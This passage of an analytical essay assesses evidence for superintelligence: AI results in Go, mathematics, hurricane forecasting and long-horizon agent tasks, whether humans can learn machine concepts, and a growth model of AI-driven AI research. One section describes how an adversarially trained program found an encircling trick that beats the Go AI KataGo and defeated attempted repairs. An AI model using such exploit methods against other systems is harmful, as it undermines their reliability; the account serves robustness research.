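AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Another copy trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Progress did not slow at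 the level of the human champion, which suggests that this level is not a natural limit.

Still, Go is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Its rules never change, both players can see everything that matters, and nobody can dispute who won. A program can also easily play millions of practice games. Klainerman points out that AlphaZero, which extended the same approach to chess, improved only within a learning framework that people had designed and fixed in advance. AlphaGo's skill was also useless for anything else. AlphaZero used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to train separately for each.

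The case of Go suggests three questions to ask about any machine's success. Could someone check the answer quickly and reliably? How much did people direct the work, for example by choosing the approach or picking the best of many attempts? Did the skill carry over to tasks the machine had not practised? Success at a task that is hard to check, with little direction and using skills learned elsewhere, is much better evidence for step two than beating the champion at another game.

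### Four results from 2026

An open problem in mathematics is a harder test than a game because nobody knows the answer or whether current methods can find it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the official statement of the problem allows. Klainerman writes that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours, and also describes the earlier human research and the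 dispute over credit that followed the proof.

Another result concerns prime numbers. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the size of its error depends on where a function called the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. Until 2026 nobody could exclude zeros from more than a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that an OpenAI model then proved that there are none to the right of 7/8, and therefore none to the left of 1/8. The error in the formula is therefore roughly *x*^(7/8) at most. For *x* = 10²⁴ that allows an error of about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would allow only about 10¹². *Quantifying the mathocalypse*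 (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

In theoretical computer science, the most surprising result was about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Methods faster than trying them all have existed for decades, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case running time always grows exponentially with *n*. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this assumption. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof.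 Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. It is still unknown whether P equals NP.

The fourth result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Some optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Programmers settle for approximate answers, and the conjecture implies that for a whole family of such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving them exactly. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. When she read OpenAI's, she found that it used a completely new kind of code, which she called "some alien craziness". (Whether people can follow such proofs belongs to step three.)

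### How much people helped, and how far the skill carried over

The last of these results and the partial one on the Riemann hypothesis were part of an OpenAI release on 6 October that covered 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. Leech and colleagues report that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The proof about the zeta function probably took far more computing.

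The machines worked on problems that people had chosen. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which questions were worth asking and stating them precisely. In other cases people and machines worked together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems as a test for AI, counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas clearly came from the machine. It did not count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and machine reasoning.

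The skill carried over much further than AlphaGo's did. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and some of them take an idea from one area to another. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his favourite trick, replacing a geometric object with one from the distant field of ergodic theory, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The systems are also not specialised theorem provers. An earlier set of ten solutions came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI described as its next major model. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them took about $2,000 of computing in total, though people then used the same model to write the papers.

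### Counting the solved problems

Famous examples can mislead, because companies publicise their successes. A better test is to take a list of problems chosen for some other reason and count how many have been resolved. djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four.

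An older study gives an idea of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still unproved a century after someone proposed them. At that rate the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in six months is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35.

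The actual number was about 90 times higher. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but no plausible correction would account for a factor of 90.

djbinder's ranking measures fame, and a famous problem need not be important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare pairs of them for importance. Leech and colleagues find that the October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of that top 500. This ranking has its own weakness, since AI systems supplied the judgements, but fame alone evidently doesn't explain the pattern.

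Only a minority of the machthe machines' results are counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through huge numbers of cases. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In the October release the share was 78 out of 372, or 21 per cent.

The same release also shows how often the model failed. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 372 and fully solved 63 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of the total. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But step two compares the model with people, who had solved none of the 4,000. A mathematician who solved 6 per cent of the problems they tried at this level would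 be the most productive in history.

Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct but denies that proving theorems is the heart of mathematics. He compares Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois, who worked in the 1820s and 1830s. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His idea transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is now largely forgotten. Klainerman has seen machines do work like Abel's but not like Galois's. He is right that a list of solved problems cannot measure this, because it leaves out new theories that answer questions nobody had asked. The evidence on new ideas is mixed. The zeta-function proof includes a new sieve, a kind of counting tool used in number theory, but Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution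 as making two existing methods compatible. The strange code in the Unique Games proof looks more like an invention. Machines are clearly superhuman at solving stated problems, but nobody has yet shown that they are superhuman at finding new problems worth solving.

### When nature keeps the score

A computer can check answers in mathematics, as it can in Go. A hurricane forecast can't be checked until the storm arrives, and it is then scored by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. A forecasting program also can't practice against copies of itself as a Go program can, and the atmosphere produces only a few dozen such storms a year.

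Google DeepMind's hurricane model, described in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better than the centre did, by up to 30 per cent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. The comparison is demanding because the centre's forecasters are among the best in the world and have used AI models themselves since 2025.

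The weather model's success is better evidence than Go that machines can surpass people in the real world, but it is narrow. The model cannot explain the risk to a mayor or decide whether to evacuate a city. It was also trained on decades of weather records, and many other fields lack comparable data.

### Work that is hard to check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the opposite kind of task in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though systems from the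 same generation had just settled some of the hardest questions in mathematics.

This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, which these tasks lack. Some sceptics conclude that machines will become superhuman at mathematics and programming but stay mediocre at everything else.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this confuses being worse at something with not improving. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because the usual training methods still work on them, though more slowly, and models apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to them. One of his examples is a benchmark of over 1,000 conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving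 more slowly than average.

Todd's distinction is correct, because METR's test of evaluation design gives a score at one date, which can't show how fast models are improving. But his evidence is biased towards tasks that can be scored, since nobody can plot progress without scores. The benchmarks therefore cover the parts of philosophy or strategy on which judges can agree, which are probably the easiest to train models on. No one has a good measure of how well machines choose a research programme for the next ten years.

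### Long projects

METR also measures how long a task AI models can handle, defining a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

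OpenAI's own researchers get less impressive results when they delegate work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish such tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Testers can check code by running it, so how easily work can be checked can't be the only thing that affects how often agents succeed.

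Models succeed half the time at a week's work in METR's tests but less than half the time at an afternoon's work inside OpenAI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives part of the explanation. Its tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software and related fields, with precise instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the time for each task start without any background, like new employees on their first day. Real research depends on earlier conversations, half-documented code and a sense of what the team is trying to achieve. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A time horizon of one week therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

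OpenAI's figures have problems of their own. Its researchers may have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. If they mostly delegate what they expect agents to manage, the rate for all research tasks would be lower than 46 per cent. On the other hand, the figures leave out tasks that an agent finished with some help. That was common earlier in the year, when more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop", as The Rundown AI notes. (How much the agents speed up AI research is a question for step four.)

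### Reliability and physical work

A program can be superhuman on average and still have strange weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He used a tactic discovered by another program, which researchers had trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. Pelrine slowly encircled a large group of KataGo's stones while playing moves elsewhere on the board as a distraction. KataGo missed the danger, which a moderately good human player would have noticed.

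Language models are uneven in a similar way. In an example from METR, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates a task needs to know in advance which group the task belongs to.

Small error rates also matter more in long projects. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Mistakes do little harm in mathematics, because a proof checker catches them and the agent tries again, but in a merger negotiation or a clinical trial, people may notice a mistake only after it has done damage.

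Physical work combines these difficulties, since practice is slow and mistakes can injure people. Driving has the best records. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet in November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, so it does not require physical skill, but understanding what a line of police cars means is a cognitive task, and most people can do it without training.

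## Step three: could machine intelligence go beyond human understanding?

Vinge's prediction that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide from one to another:

- The time claim: people cannot follow the machine's work in the time they have.
- The teaching claim: people could learn the machine's concepts, but only with long teaching.
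- The closure claim: no person could ever grasp some of the machine's concepts, even after a lifetime of good teaching.

Besides knowing that a result is true, someone who understands it can explain why it holds and use the idea on a new problem.

The time claim is the easiest to test, because we can compare how much the machines produce with how fast people read. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 712 papers, according to *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. A mathematician reading one paper a week would need almost 14 years to finish them. To support the teaching claim, researchers have to show that experts fail to use an idea at first but succeed after lessons. The closure claim is much harder to support. It would require a machine that plainly uses some concept, and able students who still don't grasp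 that concept after decades with excellent teachers. Even then, somebody might later find a better way to explain it.

### The case for a permanent limit

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality.

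Speed and numbers support only the time claim. The 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years in total. But if a person could have taken each step, a person can also follow it. Ideas that people could never grasp would have to come from quality superintelligence.

Bostrom illustrates this by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra in a thousand years of lessons, and a million chimpanzees could not work it out together. Yet a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and is made of the same kinds of cells. If such a modest biological change let us understand algebra, physics and law, a further change might make it possible to understand subjects we can no more imagine than a chimpanzee can imagine algebra.

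The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave a more general reason in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He argued that minds can differ in many ways, often with sharp breaks between designs, so human minds occupy only a small part of the range. Some machines will therefore probably think in unfamiliar ways. But an unfamiliar mind can still have ideas that we understand. For example, biologists can't see ultraviolet light as bees do, but they understand how bees use it to find nectar.

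Different minds may also arrive at the same ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network and could predict many of them accurately from its internal numbers. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Chess itself presumably makes some ideas useful to any strong player.

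The closure claim takes its name from Colin McGinn's 1989 theory of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to it. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with us. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

McGinn is right that evolution shaped our brains for survival, and it would be a lucky accident if they could also grasp everything else. But we can't use his definition to distinguish a subject we could never understand from one we haven't worked out yet. For thousands of years nobody could explain why the Sun shines, but undergraduates now learn the answer.

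### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the closure claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument comes from computer science. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, one step at a time. On this view, a machine may think faster and remember more than people, but people can make up for both by using computers, so no machine could understand anything that is in principle beyond people.

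Deutsch's view also offers an answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. An adding machine can only add, whereas a general-purpose computer can do anything computable, and later computers have improved only on its speed and memory. If the step from apes to people was a jump of this sort, from a mind that can't create explanations to one that can, there may be no further jump to make. Klainerman similarly says that whenever the human mind becomes aware that it is confined, it looks for a way out and often finds one. Unlike chimpanzees, who don't know that they are missing algebra, people can state questions that they can't yet answer. But Klainerman doesn't claim that the mind always succeeds, and people won't look for a way out of a limit they haven't noticed.

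The argument's weak point is its assumption that someone who can carry out a program can also understand it. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs about 200 billion operations to produce one fragment of a word. A person doing one operation every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 63,000 years. They would then know which fragment came out but not why, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows the rules without knowing what the characters mean.

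The theorem behind Deutsch's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. By a common estimate in psychology, a person can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. People get round this limit by grouping many details into one idea. A chess master sees a castled king where a beginner sees five pieces. A good explanation does the same for a complicated subject, so what people can understand depends on how few ideas an explanation can be reduced to.

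Some truths may have no short explanation. A statement might be true only because each of a million unrelated cases happens to come out right. A machine could check all the cases, but it wouldn't gain an insight that people lack, because there would be none to gain. The closure claim requires an explanation that is compact enough for a machine to use as a single idea but too large for a person to grasp even after a lifetime of study. Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out such an explanation. He replies that people could add to their memories with technology, which may be correct, but he thereby concedes that people as they are now might not be able to grasp it. Nobody has yet produced an example of such an explanation, however.

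### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players don't seem to use, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

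AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones it had considered. They recorded the activity inside the network at each step *t*, writing *z*⁺ₜ for the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ for a weaker one. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few large entries as possible, such that

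*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step.

Such a *v* picks out something that is more strongly present in the preferred line all the way along, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each one, they first took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

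The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in an earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the continuations AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

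| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke an attack by a pawn, then retreated it to the same square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

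This is good evidence for the teaching claim, though the experiment was small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been rises about 5 per cent of the time. The experiment also had no control group, so the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players this experienced, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

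The experiment provides little evidence about the closure claim, because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn quickly. That first filter would have removed any idea too hard to teach. The students were also among the strongest players alive, yet even they matched AlphaZero on fewer than half of the new puzzles. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing. But the lessons were short and wordless, and the grandmasters could not ask questions or try out their own moves against the program. Better teaching might have produced larger gains.

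### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that the commentators at first took for a mistake, because it placed a stone further from the edge than convention allowed. Professionals came to admire it. They also adopted an opening that the programs played constantly, in which a player invades the opponent's corner almost at once. Teachers had warned beginners against this for generations.

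Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the change in a 2023 study of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

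Some of this improvement probably comes from memory, since a professional can study openings with a program and then repeat its moves. But memorised moves stop helping once the opponent does something unexpected, and a player who continues well from there has learned more than a list of moves. People have not caught up with the programs. In January 2018 Ke Jie lost to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, even though he had a two-stone head start.

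These programs have unfamiliar weaknesses as well as unfamiliar strengths. The program from which Kellin Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the program itself. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three ways of repairing such weaknesses, including training on the attack and using a different kind of network. Newly trained attacking programs defeated all three, mostly with variations of the same encircling trick.

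A human champion who understood what it means to surround a group of stones would still recognize a surrounded group when it formed a ring. KataGo's skill probably doesn't rest on the concept of a surrounded group that people use. This supports Sloman's view that minds can differ in unexpected ways, but it doesn't support the closure claim. People needed another machine to find the weakness, but once they had seen it, an amateur could learn to exploit it and explain roughly how the trick worked.

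### Why checking can stay easy when finding is hard

A person may be able to check an answer that no person could have found. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose your boss asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With about three billion users there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying them all. But if someone hands you a list of 300 names, you only have to check

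300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

At ten seconds a pair, that is about three weeks' work in an office, and a computer could do it almost instantly.

Mathematical proofs often have the same property. In a formal proof, every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program such as Lean can check the proof. *Applying Practice to Theory* (2008) calls a proof "feasibly checkable" if mathematicians can check it in a reasonable time, even though finding it may take enormous computing power. Other computer proofs are so long that only another computer can check them.

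P versus NP is the question of whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. If P equalled NP, there would be an efficient way to find a proof of any theorem with a reasonably short formal proof, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Nobody knows of such a method, but AI systems still find many proofs because they don't need a method that works for every problem.

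People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean, since a program will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Formal proofs also have to include steps that mathematicians take for granted. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of his own account of a proof, though it is very complicated to write in Lean. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof takes up 166 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 616,000 lines in Lean. At 50 lines a page, the Lean version is about 74 times as long. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls this ratio the de Bruijn factor.

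In many other fields, an answer doesn't come with anything that people can check. Whether a chess move is the best one available depends on every possible reply, every answer to that reply and so on. Schut and colleagues had no independent proof that AlphaZero's moves were best, so they counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero. A company's ten-year strategy is even harder to check, because nobody can replay the ten years to see how a different plan would have done. In such a field, people might understand every sentence of a machine's advice and still have no good way to tell whether it was right.

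### How mathematicians digested the proofs of 2026

Even a proof that passes every check may not give people an explanation. The mathematics of 2026 is a chance to see how long they take to find one.

After OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the logic problem 3-SAT, complexity theorists began simplifying the proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own versions within days. They simplified the argument by not seeking the fastest possible algorithm. About four weeks after the proof's release, a blogger with a physics doctorate outlined the argument for a wider audience in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026).

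Researchers also started to use the result, which is better evidence that they understood it than a summary would be. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rebuild many of the hardness results that had relied on the old hypothesis, using a weaker one from 1990. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines how large a problem has to be before the new approach beats existing methods. For general 3-SAT, the paper estimates that algorithms of one such type gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

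The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easier to follow in detail. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture stated that it then never sends any two points to the same place. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find this map:

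*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the three points in a few minutes. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with a proof checker and note that other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

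None of this explains why the map works. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that it looked like "a massive miracle", because more than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel out. A day after the announcement, he explained it on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, *A*, *B* and *C*, so there are three ways to make it: *A* × *BC*, *B* × *AC* and *C* × *AB*. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, as they do in the counterexample. But a small change to the inputs can't turn one of these into another, as long as the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common.

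One part of the discovery is still not fully explained. The argument needs a certain three-dimensional set of these inputs to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, explains why certain combinations of variables appear in the map, but not why they have the coefficients they do. People understood most of the machine's discovery within a day, but partly with a machine's help, since Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations.

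These cases are not typical, because famous results attract the best mathematicians. Most of the 712 papers in the October release will not get an explanation from someone like Tao. Soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly said they had read it in full. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of his AI-assisted work on the problem to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

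This worry motivated a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving a problem is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof until it is fit for a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will produce results too quickly for this to happen, and that new ideas will never become part of the subject without mathematicians willing to do this work.

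The declaration supports the time claim, though it is sometimes cited as a sign that machines are going beyond human understanding. The signatories complain of rushed announcements and poor explanations, which would be irrelevant if people could never understand the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what a machine produces, but that this has happened before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

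Fortnow's experience also shows that human proofs can be hard to understand. As a graduate student in 1985, he checked every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. He also gave up on fully understanding the original proof of another famous result, the PCP theorem, though Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. So if experts are still puzzled by a machine's proof after a month, it would be unfair to conclude that the proof is beyond human understanding.

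Gamburd expects machines to soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because the proof checker used in training rewards them whether or not people can read the result. This is a real danger, but it comes from how developers choose to train the machines, and they could reward clarity too. Some systems already explain better than others. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though Claude may be worse at finding them.

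An unreadable proof also doesn't show that no readable one exists. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to prove a special case of Paul Erdős's conjecture about sequences of plus and minus ones. They compared the proof's size to the whole of Wikipedia, according to a blog post hosted by the French research institute Inria, and the press called it a proof that no human could check. The following year Tao proved the full conjecture in a paper that mathematicians could read.

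### How much incomprehension the argument needs

The time claim is already true in mathematics. The teaching claim has good support from chess, Go and mathematics, although the teaching has sometimes taken days rather than years. The closure claim remains a reasonable speculation. The comparison with chimpanzees gives some reason to take it seriously, and Deutsch's argument doesn't refute it. But nobody has yet found a machine's idea that people have proved unable to learn.

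Today's machines may be a poor guide to later ones, because they learned most of their mathematics from human writing. Gamburd describes a test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a machine with no access to human theories would have to settle a deep conjecture about numbers, given only its statement. Sarnak expects the machine to fail. If it succeeded, its proof might rely on concepts that nobody had taught it, and mathematicians could find out whether they could learn those concepts.

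Superintelligence before 2110 doesn't depend on the outcome of such a test. Kramnik and Gukesh could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but neither could beat it, because following a good idea someone has shown you is much easier than finding the next one. A machine could be just as far ahead of the best chemists, lawyers and diplomats even if, a week later, they understood everything it had done.

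## Step four in theory: when would AI research done by AI accelerate?

Whether Good's intelligence explosion would happen depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the effort going into further research, which speeds up progress, but researchers also use up the easy improvements, which slows it down. Economists have long studied these two effects in farming, medicine and computer chips, and their usual model of research shows when the first would outweigh the second.

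### The growth model

Let *S* stand for the quality of AI software, such as how much a system can do with a fixed amount of compute. Let *R* stand for research effort, the number of researchers adjusted for how quickly and how well they work. In suitable units, the model is

growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The growth rate is the percentage by which software improves in a year. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much the growth rate rises with additional effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes growth only 1.6 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time software becomes twice as good.

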